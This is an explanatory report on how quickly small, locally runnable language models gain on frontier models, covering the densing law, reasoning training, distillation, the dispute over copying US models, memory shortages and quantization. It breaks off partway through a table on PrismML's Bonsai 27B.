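Researchers disagree about whether better training algorithms help small models as much as large ones. *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024) found little sign that the gains grew with scale. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) argues that the gains depend heavily on scale, so developers with more compute benefit more. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) treats the 2025 result as conclusive. If that result is right, average estimates of algorithmic progress overstate what small models have gained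 from algorithms, and more of their improvement must have come from longer training, better data and distillation.

### Reasoning trades time for size

Reinforcement learning can improve a model without adding parameters. The developer gives the model problems whose answers a program can check, mostly in maths and programming, and lets it make many attempts. Training then adjusts the parameters so that the steps in successful attempts become more likely. The resulting reasoning models often check a result or start again with a different method before they answer.

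Alibaba's Qwen2.5 32B scored 47 on GPQA Diamond in September 2024. Ten weeks later, the company's reasoning model of the same size, QwQ-32B-Preview, scored 56.

A smaller model has to write longer answers to match a larger one. *Meek Models Shall Inherit the Earth* (Gundlach, Lynch and Thompson, 2025) uses a rough rule from earlier research that a model performs equally well if its training compute doubles and the compute it uses per answer halves. Efficient training compute grows with the square of a model's size, so a model half as large has a quarter of the training compute and needs four times as much compute per answer. Each of its tokens takes half as much compute, so the answer has to be eight times as long. A home computer generates those tokens twice as fast, so the user waits four times as long.

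By the same calculation, a model a tenth of the size would need a thousand times as many tokens and take a hundred times as long. Reasoning could plausibly make up for halving a model's size once or twice, but not for the difference in size between a data-centre model and one that runs on a phone. The rule is a hypothesis about average performance, and real gains vary a lot by task.

The densing law covers only base models, so it doesn't include any of this. Xiao and colleagues suggest that a future version should compare models by the compute they use per answer instead of by their size.

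### Objections to the 3.5-month figure

Xiao and colleagues say that the growth rate depends on the benchmarks and reference models. One reason is the S-shaped curve relating loss to score. Near the top of a test's range, a small rise in score implies a large drop in loss. Going from 90% to 95% of the range implies almost twice as large a drop as going from 50% to 60%. When models are close to the maximum on an old test, small differences in score therefore become large differences in effective size.

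The models in the reference family are also very small. The largest has 0.8 billion parameters, so an effective size of 27 billion means extending the curve more than 30-fold. Their training data came from MiniCPM, a model series built by the same team. Another team's reference models might have given a different rate, though this doesn't make the result wrong.

Contamination could also inflate the trend. All five benchmarks are public, and a model trained on the questions looks denser than it is. Xiao and colleagues left out instruction-tuned models partly for this reason, but they note that many developers now mix similar data into earlier stages of training. They also took scores from developers' own reports where they could. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (2026) found no comparable growth in how many obscure facts a model of a given size can recall, so the law doesn't hold for every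 ability.

Other methods give slower rates. *The Price of Progress* (Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues, 2025) measured how much the price of running a whole benchmark fell for a given score between April 2024 and autumn 2025. It multiplied the number of tokens each model used by the cheapest market price per token, so a model that writes longer answers costs more. Among models that were the best value at release, prices fell about fivefold per year on GPQA Diamond and twelvefold on a set of competition maths problems.

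Some of that fall reflects competition and cheaper chips. To isolate technical progress, the researchers looked only at open-weight models, which should sell for close to their running costs because any company can host them. After adjusting for the fall in hardware prices, they found a remaining gain of 3.2-fold per year on GPQA Diamond and 3.3-fold on the maths problems. These estimates are very uncertain, with 90% ranges of roughly 1.5 to 7 and 1.4 to 8, respectively.

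| Source | What improves | Gain per year | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Densing law, journal version | Parameters needed for a given score | about 11-fold | 3.5 months |
| *The Price of Progress* | Computing cost of running a benchmark at a given score | about 3-fold | about 7.5 months |
| Mertens and colleagues | Training compute for a given score, from advances all developers share | a little over 3-fold | about 7 months |
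| *Algorithmic progress in language models* | Training compute for a given performance | 2.8-fold | about 8 months |

The three slower estimates agree well, but they aren't fully independent because Neil Thompson of MIT is an author of all three. They also don't measure model size, which has shrunk faster. If the parameters needed for a given capability had halved only every 7.5 months, a 32-billion-parameter model would not have matched GPT-4 until late 2026, about two years later than one actually did. Training a small model on ten times more data makes it denser without making its training any more efficient. Longer reasoning raises its score but also the computation needed for each answer. The densing law is therefore more relevant to whether a model will fit on a graphics card, while *The Price of Progress* is more relevant to how long the user will wait for an answer.

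The measured rate of improvement also depends on which models are counted. When the price study included every open-weight model, not just the best value at each date, prices on GPQA Diamond fell only 1.2-fold per year, and the 90% range included no fall. The researchers suggest that many developers had goals other than a cheap score on that test. The densing law likewise tracks only the best model at each date, so a typical small model has probably improved more slowly than either headline rate suggests.

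Some studies of training compute show much larger gains. Mertens and colleagues found that the least compute any major developer used to reach a fixed MMLU-Pro score fell 50-fold, or 8,000-fold when they included small developers. But that score was only 15% after correction for guessing, or about 24% of the questions answered correctly, which is slightly less than Mistral 7B's result in 2023.

Estimates like these also depend on how much scores rise with compute when nothing else changes. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) reports that compute had a much weaker effect in the Llama 3.1 family than in the first two LLaMA generations, for reasons that are unclear.

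### Will small models converge on large ones?

In *Meek Models*, Gundlach and colleagues argue that large models will eventually lose most of their advantage because returns to compute diminish. They compare a developer who spends $1,000 on training every year with one whose spending starts at $1,000 and grows 3.6-fold each year. Both also benefit from better algorithms (2.8-fold per year) and better chips (1.4-fold per year), so effective compute grows 3.9-fold per year for the small developer and 14-fold for the large one.

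Loss falls with compute C according to

L = 1,070 × C^(−0.155) + 1.7

No amount of compute can bring the loss below 1.7. The large developer gets close to this limit first and then has little left to gain, while the small one keeps improving. With these numbers, the difference in loss peaks at 0.20 after 3.3 years, then falls to 0.09 after ten years and 0.01 after twenty. With an older estimate of how loss depends on compute, the peak comes after about ten years.

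The gap closed much faster when the researchers modelled a user with a fixed budget for running models. They infer from falling prices that the effective model size such a user can afford grows ninefold per year, close to the densing law's rate.

The small models people run at home cost little to run but far more to train than the $1,000 model. At the paper's rate of 10¹⁷ operations per dollar, Llama 3 8B cost over $7 million to train. If companies keep spending heavily on small models, these could stay closer to the frontier than the argument implies. However, a model of fixed size also has the limit aN^(−α), which a fixed budget does not impose.

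The paper's data are mixed. Among models sold at $0.50 to $1 per million tokens, the best came much closer to the overall leader on MMLU-Pro. When the researchers sorted models by number of parameters, which is more relevant to home hardware, the gap looked constant or even growing, a result they call inconclusive. They predict the peak for 7-billion-parameter models in about 2027, assuming such models were state of the art around 2023. That start date is hard to accept, since GPT-3 already had 175 billion parameters in 2020. An earlier start would put the peak in 2023 or before.

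A year later, *Two AI Metrics Diverged* (Fogelson, Brown and colleagues, 2026), from the same MIT group, qualified the conclusion by showing that convergence depends on the measure. If the measure has a maximum, as a test score does, small and large models always converge in the long run. If it has no maximum, they converge only if it grows more slowly than log(log C), which is extremely slow.

Suppose a small model gets 99% of individual steps right and a frontier model gets 99.9% right. Their scores on a test of single steps differ by only 0.9 percentage points. But if every step of a longer task has to succeed, the small model has a 50% chance of completing about 69 steps, while the frontier model has the same chance of completing about 693 (0.693 divided by the error rate). Under the Chinchilla formula, halving the error rate takes about 90 times as much training compute, so the small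 model would need far more compute to catch up.

Whether a small model is enough depends on the use. Fogelson and colleagues give the example of chess, where engines keep improving but a cheap phone can already beat the world champion, which is enough for most players. Likewise, a programmer who checks an AI's work every few hours will notice less and less difference between models, but one who wants to let it work unsupervised for as long as possible will continue to benefit from the largest model available.

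Convergence could also take years. Even on a test with a maximum score, the gap widens before it narrows. If the leading companies keep their best methods secret, small developers will improve more slowly than they do in the model.

Gundlach and colleagues are least sure about reinforcement learning and synthetic data. Their argument assumes that all models learn from the same fixed body of human text, so large ones eventually run out of things to learn. A model trained on new problems of its own doesn't have this limit, and a company with more compute can train it on more of them.

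## How much does distillation from larger models contribute?

In distillation, a small model (the student) learns from the outputs of a larger one (the teacher). In early 2025, a 32-billion-parameter student scored 73% on a set of competition maths problems, while the same starting model scored only 47% after reinforcement learning without a teacher. The benefit was smaller on science questions, which depend more on knowledge. Nobody has measured how much distillation shortens the lag, but a rough estimate for that one model is six weeks to four months.

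### Copying the teacher's probabilities

A language model gives every token in its vocabulary a score, called a logit, and converts these scores into probabilities for the next token. In ordinary training, the target is the token that comes next in the text, which doesn't show how plausible the alternatives were. Geoffrey Hinton, Oriol Vinyals and Jeff Dean described a more informative target in *Distilling the Knowledge in a Neural Network* (2015), the teacher's probabilities for all the options.

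The probability of token a is

p(a) = exp(z_a ÷ τ) ÷ Σ exp(z_b ÷ τ)

where z_a is its logit and the sum runs over the whole vocabulary. The temperature τ is normally 1, and higher values make the probabilities more even. The student then learns by reducing

loss = −τ² × Σ p_teacher(a) × ln p_student(a)

Suppose the text so far is "The capital of Australia is" and there are only three possible next tokens. The teacher's logits are 4, 2 and 0, and the student's are 1, 0 and 0.

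| Token | Teacher, τ = 1 | Teacher, τ = 2 | Student, τ = 1 | Push from ordinary training | Push from distillation, τ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Canberra | 0.867 | 0.665 | 0.576 | +0.424 | +0.291 |
| Sydney | 0.117 | 0.245 | 0.212 | −0.212 | −0.095 |
| Paris | 0.016 | 0.090 | 0.212 | −0.212 | −0.196 |

At τ = 1 the loss is 0.867 × 0.551 + 0.117 × 1.551 + 0.016 × 1.551 = 0.68. It can't fall below 0.44, its value when the student's probabilities equal the teacher's. The last two columns show how hard each kind of training pushes the student's logits up or down, calculated as the target probability minus the student's. Ordinary training pushes the two wrong answers, Sydney and Paris, down equally, while distillation pushes Paris down twice as hard as Sydney because the teacher gives Sydney a much higher probability.

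A higher temperature gives unlikely tokens more weight but shrinks the gradients by a factor of roughly τ². Multiplying the distillation loss by τ² compensates, so developers can change the temperature without changing the balance between this loss and the ordinary one. Hinton and his colleagues found that including a little of the ordinary loss helps. A small student can't match the teacher exactly, so it is better for its errors to lean towards the correct answer.

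This method needs the teacher's logits, which in practice means access to its weights. The two models also need the same vocabulary, or a way to translate between them. Qwen3.8 27B has a vocabulary of about 248,000 tokens, so storing every probability at 16 bits would take half a megabyte per token of text, or 500,000 terabytes for a trillion tokens. Developers therefore run the teacher during training or store only the probabilities of the most likely tokens.

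### Training on the teacher's text

A developer can also send the teacher questions, save its answers and train the student on them like any other text. Developers trained Alpaca and Vicuna this way. The method only requires querying the teacher, so it works with closed models too.

Each token of text carries less information than a full set of probabilities. In the example, the teacher would write "Canberra" 87% of the time, and the student would need many samples to learn that Sydney is a more likely mistake than Paris. The student can also learn how to work through a problem if the teacher is a reasoning model and its steps are visible. When the company hides those steps, outsiders get only the final answers.

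### On-policy distillation

A student model trained only on the teacher's text is not trained to recover from its own mistakes. When it generates an answer, an early error can lead to a situation that the teacher's text never covered.

In on-policy distillation the student writes the answer, and the teacher calculates how likely it would have been to write each of the same tokens. Training usually reduces the reverse KL divergence:

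Σ p_student(a) × ln(p_student(a) ÷ p_teacher(a))

In the example, the student writes "Paris" 21% of the time and the teacher less than 2%. The student's penalty for writing "Paris" is therefore ln(0.212 ÷ 0.016) = 2.6, while its penalty for writing "Canberra" is −0.4, which amounts to a reward. Because the sum weights each token by how often the student writes it, most of the correction falls on tokens the student tends to write and the teacher wouldn't.

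*The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) explains why on-policy distillation can be more efficient than reinforcement learning. Reinforcement learning gives a 10,000-token answer a single reward for being right or wrong. On-policy distillation scores each token separately, so the scores can show where the student model went wrong.

The teacher has to score each token of text that another model generated. Anyone can do this with an open-weight teacher, but companies that sell access to closed models generally don't offer it.

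Developers often combine the methods. In *Bridging Reasoning Trajectories in On-Policy Distillation via Near-Future Guidance* (2026), a 4-billion-parameter student first trained on 20,000 solutions from a 30-billion-parameter teacher. It then generated four answers to each of 50,000 new prompts, and the teacher scored them. The teacher doesn't have to be very large. *Does On-Policy Distillation Need to Complete Every Rollout?* (2026) reports that distillation from a 4-billion-parameter teacher raised a 1.7-billion-parameter base model's maths score from 11.7% to about 30% in 250 training steps. Most of the gain came in the first 50 steps.

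### Distillation against reinforcement learning

*DeepSeek-R1* (2025) compares distillation with its main alternative, reinforcement learning, as ways to turn Alibaba's Qwen2.5 32B into a reasoning model. In one attempt, DeepSeek trained the base model by reinforcement learning on maths, programming and science problems for more than 10,000 steps. In the other, it fine-tuned the model on 800,000 samples generated with R1, without reinforcement learning.

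In *s1*, Muennighoff, Yang and colleagues (2025) showed that far fewer examples can produce much of the gain. They collected about 59,000 questions, and Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking wrote out its reasoning and an answer for each. They removed badly formatted examples and questions that Qwen2.5 7B or 32B could already solve. They then chose 1,000 of the remaining examples across 50 subject areas, favouring those with long reasoning. Fine-tuning Qwen2.5 32B on this set took 26 minutes on 16 data-centre chips, or about seven chip-hours.

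The table compares these models with two others of the same size. AIME 2024 is a set of 30 problems from a US competition for high-school students.

| Model | Teacher (its AIME score) | Examples | AIME 2024 | GPQA Diamond |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct | – | – | 26.7 | 49.0 |
| Qwen2.5-32B-Zero | none; reinforcement learning | – | 47.0 | 55.0 |
| s1-32B, basic version | Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking (60.0) | 1,000 | 50.0 | 56.6 |
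| Sky-T1 | QwQ-32B-Preview (50.0) | 17,000 | 43.3 | 56.8 |
| Bespoke-32B | DeepSeek-R1 (79.8) | 17,000 | 63.3 | 58.1 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | DeepSeek-R1 (79.8) | 800,000 | 72.6 | 62.1 |

Seven chip-hours of fine-tuning gave s1-32B slightly higher scores than DeepSeek's long reinforcement learning run. The comparison isn't entirely fair, because s1-32B started from a version that Alibaba had already trained to follow instructions. Adding the word "Wait" where the model would have stopped reasoning made it continue, which raised its AIME score further, to 56.7.

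Muennighoff and colleagues checked Gemini's solutions in the training set and found that only 54% were correct. A thousand examples, almost half of them wrong, can't have taught the model much mathematics. They more likely taught it to reason at length with what it already knew. The choice of examples still mattered, since training on 1,000 picked at random gave much worse results. Training on all 59,000 did not give substantially better results than training on the chosen 1,000.

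Sky-T1 and Bespoke-32B were trained on the same number of examples, but Bespoke-32B scores 20 points higher on AIME, probably because it learned from R1, a much better teacher than Sky-T1's QwQ-32B-Preview. The two are almost level on GPQA Diamond. DeepSeek's own 32B distillation of R1 closed 86% of the gap between Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct and R1 on AIME, but only 58% on GPQA Diamond. Distillation seems to transfer reasoning habits more completely than scientific knowledge.

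The student's size matters too. Trained on the same 800,000 samples, a model with 1.5 billion parameters scored 28.9 on AIME and 33.8 on GPQA Diamond. DeepSeek points out that this model beat GPT-4o at maths, but GPT-4o scored 49.9 on GPQA Diamond and solved almost twice as many problems in a programming test.

Distillation may be especially important for models that run on phones. DeepSeek first tried reinforcement learning on a 7-billion-parameter model and a 16-billion-parameter mixture-of-experts model, but their AIME scores barely improved and they repeated themselves as their answers grew longer. It later had some success using reinforcement learning on a 7-billion-parameter maths model, which scored 22.3 on AIME, compared with 7.9 for Alibaba's instruction-tuned version. The 7-billion-parameter model distilled from R1 scored 55.5, although it had a newer base model.

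Alibaba came to a similar conclusion with Qwen3. Its two flagship models, with 32 billion and 235 billion parameters, went through four stages of post-training, including two of reinforcement learning. The *Qwen3 Technical Report* (2025) describes a shorter process for six smaller models, with 0.6 to 30 billion parameters. Each smaller model first trained on answers from larger models, then wrote its own answers and learned to match the probabilities that one of the flagships assigned to the words in them.

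Alibaba also compared on-policy distillation with reinforcement learning on a small model. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* reports that distillation reached 74.4% on AIME 2024 in 1,800 GPU-hours, while reinforcement learning reached 67.6% in 17,920. Alibaba says distillation also raised the chance that at least one of 64 attempts at a problem was correct, so the small model hadn't just learned to repeat one kind of solution.

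Both companies leave out the cost of training the teacher, which is reasonable if they would have built it anyway. Their results also depend on how good their reinforcement learning was at the time. DeepSeek says that reinforcement learning after distillation could substantially improve its students.

### When is ordinary training better?

Distillation doesn't always beat ordinary training on text. Busbridge, Shidani and colleagues (2025), in *Distillation Scaling Laws*, studied this at Apple with models of 143 million to 12.6 billion parameters and up to 512 billion training tokens. Their students learned only from the teacher's probabilities, at a temperature of 1, which worked best. The formula they fitted has this general form:

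L_student = L_teacher + h × (A ÷ N^α + B ÷ D^β)^γ

L is the loss on ordinary text, N is the student's parameter count and D is the number of tokens it trains on. The teacher's size and training data affect the student only through the teacher's loss. The factor h depends on how that loss compares with the loss the student could reach by ordinary training.

A better teacher's predictions are more accurate but harder for the student to copy. Past a certain point, the added difficulty outweighs the gain in accuracy, and a better teacher produces a worse student. Researchers call this the capacity gap. The strongest frontier model therefore isn't necessarily the best teacher for a model small enough to run on a phone.

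Busbridge and colleagues found that distillation is more efficient than ordinary training only if the student's training budget is below a threshold, which rises with the student's size, and the teacher already exists or has other uses. With enough data or computing power, ordinary training always catches up. If a developer has to train a teacher just to produce one student, it would do better to spend the whole budget on the student.

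Using an existing teacher also takes compute. Running a model takes about a third as many operations per parameter and token as training one, so running a teacher ten times the student's size takes more than three times as much compute as training the student, unless the developer can save the teacher's outputs and reuse them.

Many of the small models people run at home were trained on far more text than any model in Apple's study. Llama 3 8B, for example, was trained on about 30 times as much. Applying the law to such models suggests that distillation from the start of training helps them little, but this is a long extrapolation. Busbridge and colleagues note that Google and Apple have both reported better models from this kind of distillation, while another group found the opposite.

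These findings are consistent with the results from DeepSeek and Alibaba. Apple's experiments measured how well models predict ordinary web text, which a student can learn from the same kind of text as its teacher. R1 acquired much of its reasoning through reinforcement learning, so training a student on more web text would not have replaced training it on R1's solutions.

### Muse Glimmer

Meta's Muse Glimmer is an example of distillation by a company with full access to a closed teacher. Meta released the 30-billion-parameter model on 10 August 2026, and Engadget's *Meta's 'open source' Muse Glimmer model can run on a single computer* says it is based on the closed model Muse Spark 1.2. According to the newsletter AI Central, Meta first trained Glimmer to match Spark's probabilities, then added long documents and agentic tasks, and finished with fine-tuning, on-policy distillation and reinforcement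 learning. Compressed to 4 bits, the model takes less than 20 GB.

In Meta's own tests, Glimmer did best at using software tools. It scored 75.5 on MCP Atlas, a test of multi-step tool use, against 62.5 for Qwen3.6 27B. It scored slightly below Qwen on SWE-bench Verified, a test of repairing real software, and about ten points below it at operating a computer.

Independent results were weaker. Artificial Analysis gave Glimmer a hallucination rate of 82%, compared with 49% for Qwen3.6 27B, because it tended to answer confidently when it lacked the knowledge. Qwen3.8 27B came out four days after Glimmer and did much better on the Progress Index.

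Glimmer is therefore weak evidence about how much distillation contributes, because these models differ in their data, design and training budgets as well as their teachers. It does show that distilling from one's own large closed model isn't enough to produce the best small model. Engadget notes that people see Spark itself as weaker than its rivals from OpenAI and Anthropic, which may be part of the reason.

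### Do students copy style or ability?

The best-known case against distillation is Gudibande, Wallace and colleagues' *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs*, published in May 2023, when models like Vicuna seemed to have almost caught up with ChatGPT. The researchers fine-tuned GPT-2 and two LLaMA models, with 1.5 to 13 billion parameters, on up to 150 million tokens of ChatGPT's output, most of it from conversations that users had posted online.

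About 70 crowd workers compared answers to 255 prompts without knowing which model had written them, and rated about 70% of the imitation model's answers as good as ChatGPT's or better. But on tests of knowledge and programming, the imitation models did no better than the LLaMA models they were built on, and sometimes did worse. On Natural Questions, a set of factual questions, LLaMA-13B's score fell from 20 to 15 after training on the conversations, while ChatGPT scored 31.

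The imitation models had learned mostly style. When ChatGPT answered with a list, the original LLaMA also did so 13% of the time, the best imitation model 81%, and ChatGPT itself, when asked again, 83%. The share of answers with an authoritative tone rose from 57% for LLaMA to 98% for the best imitation model. Crowd workers without specialist knowledge could easily miss the mistakes, and GPT-4 showed the same bias as a judge.

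Narrow imitation worked much better than broad imitation. Gudibande and colleagues had ChatGPT write 6,000 questions and answers like those in Natural Questions. Training on these raised LLaMA-13B's score on Natural Questions from 20 to 27, closing almost two thirds of the gap to ChatGPT. They concluded that broad imitation would need an enormous and far more varied dataset, and that developers of open models would gain more by improving their base models.

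Part of this critique doesn't apply to the reasoning models of 2025. AIME and GPQA Diamond have answer keys, so s1-32B and the models distilled from R1 can't have improved just by sounding confident. They also had advantages over the 2023 imitation models. Qwen2.5 32B was a far better base model than LLaMA-13B, and the training text included the teacher's reasoning as well as its answers. The examples were also mostly maths and science problems like those in the tests, so their training was closer to the narrow imitation that had already worked in 2023.

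The later results don't show that a student can learn a teacher's general knowledge from a modest amount of its text. R1's students gained less on GPQA Diamond than on maths, and Muse Glimmer's confident wrong answers are the kind of failure Gudibande and colleagues described. Their point about base models also still holds, since the 1.5-billion-parameter student scored almost 44 points lower on AIME than the 32-billion-parameter one after both trained on the same 800,000 samples from R1.

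### What this means for the lag

Distillation takes little time once the larger "teacher" model has the ability that the smaller "student" is meant to learn. Developers who rely on someone else's closed model have to wait for its release, but a company can distil its own model before releasing it. DeepSeek published R1 and its students together, so people with a graphics card could run a student of R1 as soon as anyone could download R1.

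The student model still wasn't as good as its teacher. Qwen3 30B-A3B-2507, the first model able to run on a consumer graphics card that matched o1 on the Artificial Analysis index, came six months later. It was an update of a model that Alibaba had distilled from its flagship models, but the *Qwen3 Technical Report* predates the update and doesn't cover its training.

In the DeepSeek comparison, the distilled 32-billion-parameter model scored seven points higher on GPQA Diamond than the version trained by reinforcement learning. The best frontier score on that benchmark rose by about two points a month between GPT-4 and o1, and by almost four a month between GPT-4o and o1. At those rates, distillation saved roughly two to four months.

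Alibaba's QwQ-32B suggests that distillation gave people with a graphics card a shorter head start. It came out in March 2025, about six weeks after the models distilled from R1, and Alibaba reports a GPQA Diamond score of 65.6, above the distilled model's 62.1. The head start was therefore only about six weeks if Alibaba trained QwQ-32B without help from larger models, and longer if it used their outputs.

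A company's decisions about what to release can matter more than distillation. OpenAI announced o3 more than seven months before it released gpt-oss-20b, so it had a much stronger model available as a teacher. gpt-oss-20b still scored below o1 on the Artificial Analysis index. OpenAI may have had commercial reasons not to give away a better model.

### The dispute over copying US models

Many people in the industry believe that Chinese companies owe much of their recent progress to distilling US models. Several leading Chinese companies deny it, according to Tom's Hardware's *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*.

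Distillation's contribution is hard to measure partly because a model can learn from another company's outputs without anyone intending it. The web now contains a great deal of text written by ChatGPT and similar models. DeepSeek acknowledges that some pages in the training data for R1's base model contained many answers from OpenAI's models, and that the base model may have learned from them indirectly. It says it did not intentionally add text from OpenAI's models in the final phase of pre-training. Outsiders can't check this denial, which applies only to that phase of that model's training.

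Researchers in the US, as well as Chinese companies, have deliberately collected closed models' answers to train their own models. Stanford researchers made Alpaca from an OpenAI model's answers, and Muennighoff and colleagues, most of them at US universities, used Gemini's. Distilling an open-weight model is usually uncontroversial, since licences like R1's allow it.

R1 is hard to explain as a copy of o1, because OpenAI hid o1's full reasoning from users and left outsiders little to train on. DeepSeek also published a method that doesn't need a teacher's reasoning. It trained R1-Zero from the base model, rewarding only correct answers and the right format, and the model's AIME score rose from 15.6 to 77.9. To rule out earlier exposure to reasoning text, DeepSeek repeated the experiment with the 7-billion-parameter maths model, which came out before o1, and again saw a clear gain. None of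 this shows how much the base model had gained from text by OpenAI's models.

In *Open models in perpetual catch-up*, Lambert (2026) thinks that open models probably keep up in large part through constant distillation from the best closed models. He knows the field well from working on open models at the research institute Ai2, but this is a judgement rather than a measurement. He also thinks distillation matters less as the use of reinforcement learning grows, because models increasingly learn from their own attempts at a task.

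US companies have made their models harder to copy. Anthropic described stronger defences against distillation in October 2026, and companies increasingly obscure their models' reasoning. Tom's Hardware cites a report that the lack of visible reasoning is now a problem for DeepSeek. Even if Chinese models fell further behind after these changes, that would not show that they had depended on distillation, because the US also tightened restrictions on renting advanced chips at about the same time, and Artificial Analysis changed its index. It is therefore unknown how much of the catching up came from copying US models.

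For people who run models at home, these defences mainly affect how soon a large open-weight model reaches a new level of capability. After that, any developer can download the model, see its full reasoning and use all three methods of distillation. Companies can also keep distilling their own closed models, as Meta did with Muse Glimmer.

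## How much do compression and better hardware contribute?

Compressing models to about 4 bits per parameter shortens the lag on a gaming graphics card by five to eleven months. The growth in card memory since 2023 has shortened it by four months at most. These are rough estimates, but better models clearly account for most of the progress, because consumer memory has barely grown and people could already run 4-bit models in March 2023.

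### Consumer memory since 2020

Nvidia's top gaming card has gained only 8 GB of memory in six years. Until 2025 the price per gigabyte hardly changed, and then it more than tripled.

| Top gaming card | Memory | Price | Price per GB |
|---|---|---|---|
| RTX 3090 (2020) | 24 GB | $1,499 at launch | $62 |
| RTX 4090 (2022) | 24 GB | $1,599 at launch | $67 |
| RTX 5090 (2025) | 32 GB | $1,999 at launch | $62 |
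| RTX 5090 (November 2026) | 32 GB | close to $7,000 | about $220 |

The MacBook Pro's maximum memory has been 128 GB since November 2023. AMD's Gorgon Halo chip now supports 192 GB, and Tom's Hardware's *AMD attempts to get ahead of expected RTX Spark launch* reports prices upwards of $7,099 for some of the first devices. Apple's Mac Studio, a desktop, goes up to 512 GB.

### The memory shortage

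Memory prices began to rise in autumn 2025, when AI companies were planning their data centres for 2026 and beyond. *Is the Memory Shortage Intentional?* (Burch, 2026) reports that stocks of DRAM, the working memory of computers and phones, fell from 9.5 weeks of supply in July 2025 to three weeks in early December. By February 2026, DRAM prices had risen by more than 600%. The chipmaker SK Hynix expects the shortage to last until 2028.

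Burch also suggests that OpenAI may be buying more memory than it needs to stop people running models at home. She estimates that its planned data centres need less than 30% of the memory it has ordered. But she compares their needs with a full year of deliveries at a rate she doesn't expect before about 2029. OpenAI could instead be securing future supply, and nothing in her article shows that the company wants to keep memory from consumers.

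In December 2025 the research firm TrendForce expected laptop makers to raise prices and cut memory, according to SlashGear's *The Era Of Affordable High-RAM Laptops Could Be Coming To An End*. TrendForce forecast that mid-range laptops would go back to 8 GB, expensive phones would stop at 12 GB and cheap phones would return to 4 GB. Apple kept 16 GB in its cheapest MacBook Pro, but that model costs $1,999, up from its predecessor's starting price of $1,599 in October 2025.

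If the operating system and other programs need about 5 GB, cutting memory from 16 GB to 8 GB leaves 3 GB for a model instead of 11 GB, roughly a quarter as much. At the densing law's rate of one halving every 3.5 months, small models would need about seven months to make up for that.

Machines built for running models at home have also become more expensive. HotHardware's *Ryzen AI Halo Review* (2026) gives a July price of $4,700 for Nvidia's DGX Spark, a small desktop with 128 GB of memory. By November a nearly identical Dell machine cost $10,000, according to Tom's Hardware's *Going deep on local AI performance benchmarking with Apple's Mac Studio*. The 256 GB Mac Studio in that test cost $12,300, and buyers had to wait 13 to 15 weeks for one.

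### What quantization costs

Each bit that quantization removes makes the rounding steps about twice as wide, which roughly doubles the typical rounding error. Going from 4 bits to 2 makes the error about five times as large.

*Which Quantization Should I Use?* (Kurt, 2026) measured how compression affects scores by testing 13 llama.cpp formats on Llama 3.1 8B. *Quantization Inflates Reasoning* (Lian, Krichene and colleagues, 2026) tested several rounding methods on reasoning models. PrismML, a start-up that makes heavily compressed models, compares versions of Qwen3.6 27B in its model card, *Ternary Bonsai 27B gguf*. The table shows the change in average scores, in points. A range covers different formats or methods with the same number of bits.

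| Bits | Llama 3.1 8B (Kurt, five tests) | Qwen3 4B (Lian and colleagues, six reasoning tests) | Qwen3 30B (Lian and colleagues, same tests) | Qwen3.6 27B (PrismML, 15 tests) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | −0.1 | – | – | – |
| 4 | −0.3 to −1.5 | +0.7 to −11.3 | +2.5 to −0.7 | −0.1 |
| 3 | −0.7 to −4.0 | −5.4 to −26.8 | −0.1 to −10.4 | – |
| 2 | – | – | – | −12.3 |

The gains at 4 bits are almost certainly due to chance, since Lian and colleagues used at most 100 questions per test. The loss of 11.3 points came from the simplest method, which rounds every parameter to the nearest step. With better methods, 4-bit compression lowers scores only slightly, at least for models of this size. The "2-bit" file of Qwen3.6 27B averages 2.8 bits per parameter, and the "4-bit" file averages 5.2.

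At 3 bits, the choice of format matters a great deal. Kurt's smallest 3-bit file lost four points, while a file about 0.6 GB larger lost less than one point.

Compression lowers scores most on tasks that need long reasoning. The smallest 3-bit version of Llama 3.1 8B lost nine points on GSM8K, the school maths test, but less than one on HellaSwag, a multiple-choice test of common sense. The 2-bit version of Qwen3.6 27B scored 89 on MMLU-Redux, a corrected version of MMLU, compared with 93 at full precision, but its score on the 2026 AIME competition problems fell from 93 to 57.5. Someone who tried the compressed model only on a few general questions could easily miss this loss.

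The likely reason is that small errors accumulate. A rounding error changes a multiple-choice answer only if it makes another option the most probable. In a 20,000-token solution, rounding errors have thousands of chances to make the model choose a token that leads it toward a wrong answer.

Compressed models also tend to reason for longer. Lian and colleagues found that Qwen3 30B wrote 4 to 14% more reasoning tokens at 4 bits with the better methods, and 19 to 60% more at 3 bits. On a home machine, a 4-bit model reads about a third as much data per token as the uncompressed model, so the extra tokens cancel only a small part of the speed gain. *Extreme Low-Bit Inference in Reasoning Models* (2026) describes 2-bit models that repeat themselves in loops and run out of tokens before they answer. The effect was mild in Qwen3 32B and much stronger in Qwen3 8B.

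Tool use shows a similar pattern. On a test of calling software tools over several rounds, Qwen3 30B scored 56% at full precision, 54% at 4 bits and 47% at 3 bits. Qwen3 4B scored 52%, 51% and 31% at the same three levels.

Some of these losses are avoidable. Many methods run a small sample of text through the model to find which rounding errors do the most harm. When Lian and colleagues used the model's own maths reasoning as the sample instead of Wikipedia text, the average score of a 3-bit Qwen3 4B rose from 28% to 65%. Training the model while simulating the rounding raised the score to 68%, compared with 73% at full precision.

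Retraining helps even more at 2 bits. *ThinkBit* (2026) reports that a retrained 2-bit Qwen3 8B scored 92.2 on MATH-500, a set of competition problems, while the smallest downloadable 2-bit file scored 35.2. On the harder AIME problems, the retrained model scored 46.9, compared with 71.2 for the full-precision version. *Right On Q* (2026) reports that 3-bit versions of Qwen3 4B and 8B, retrained on reasoning the models had written themselves, came within four points of their full-precision averages on nine benchmarks.

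### Bonsai 27B

In July 2026 PrismML released Bonsai 27B, a version of Qwen3.6 27B that stores each parameter as either −1 or +1. Every group of 128 parameters shares a 16-bit scale, so each parameter takes an average of 1 + 16 ÷ 128 = 1.125 bits. The model takes up 3.9 GB. An app on an iPhone with 12 GB of memory can use about 6 GB, according to PrismML's *Announcing Bonsai 27B*, so the model fits with some room left for the text it is processing.

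The first two columns of scores are PrismML's. The last column divides Bonsai's distance from a perfect score by that of the original model.

| Category | Qwen3.6 27B | 1-bit Bonsai 27B | Increase in errors |
|---|---|---|---|
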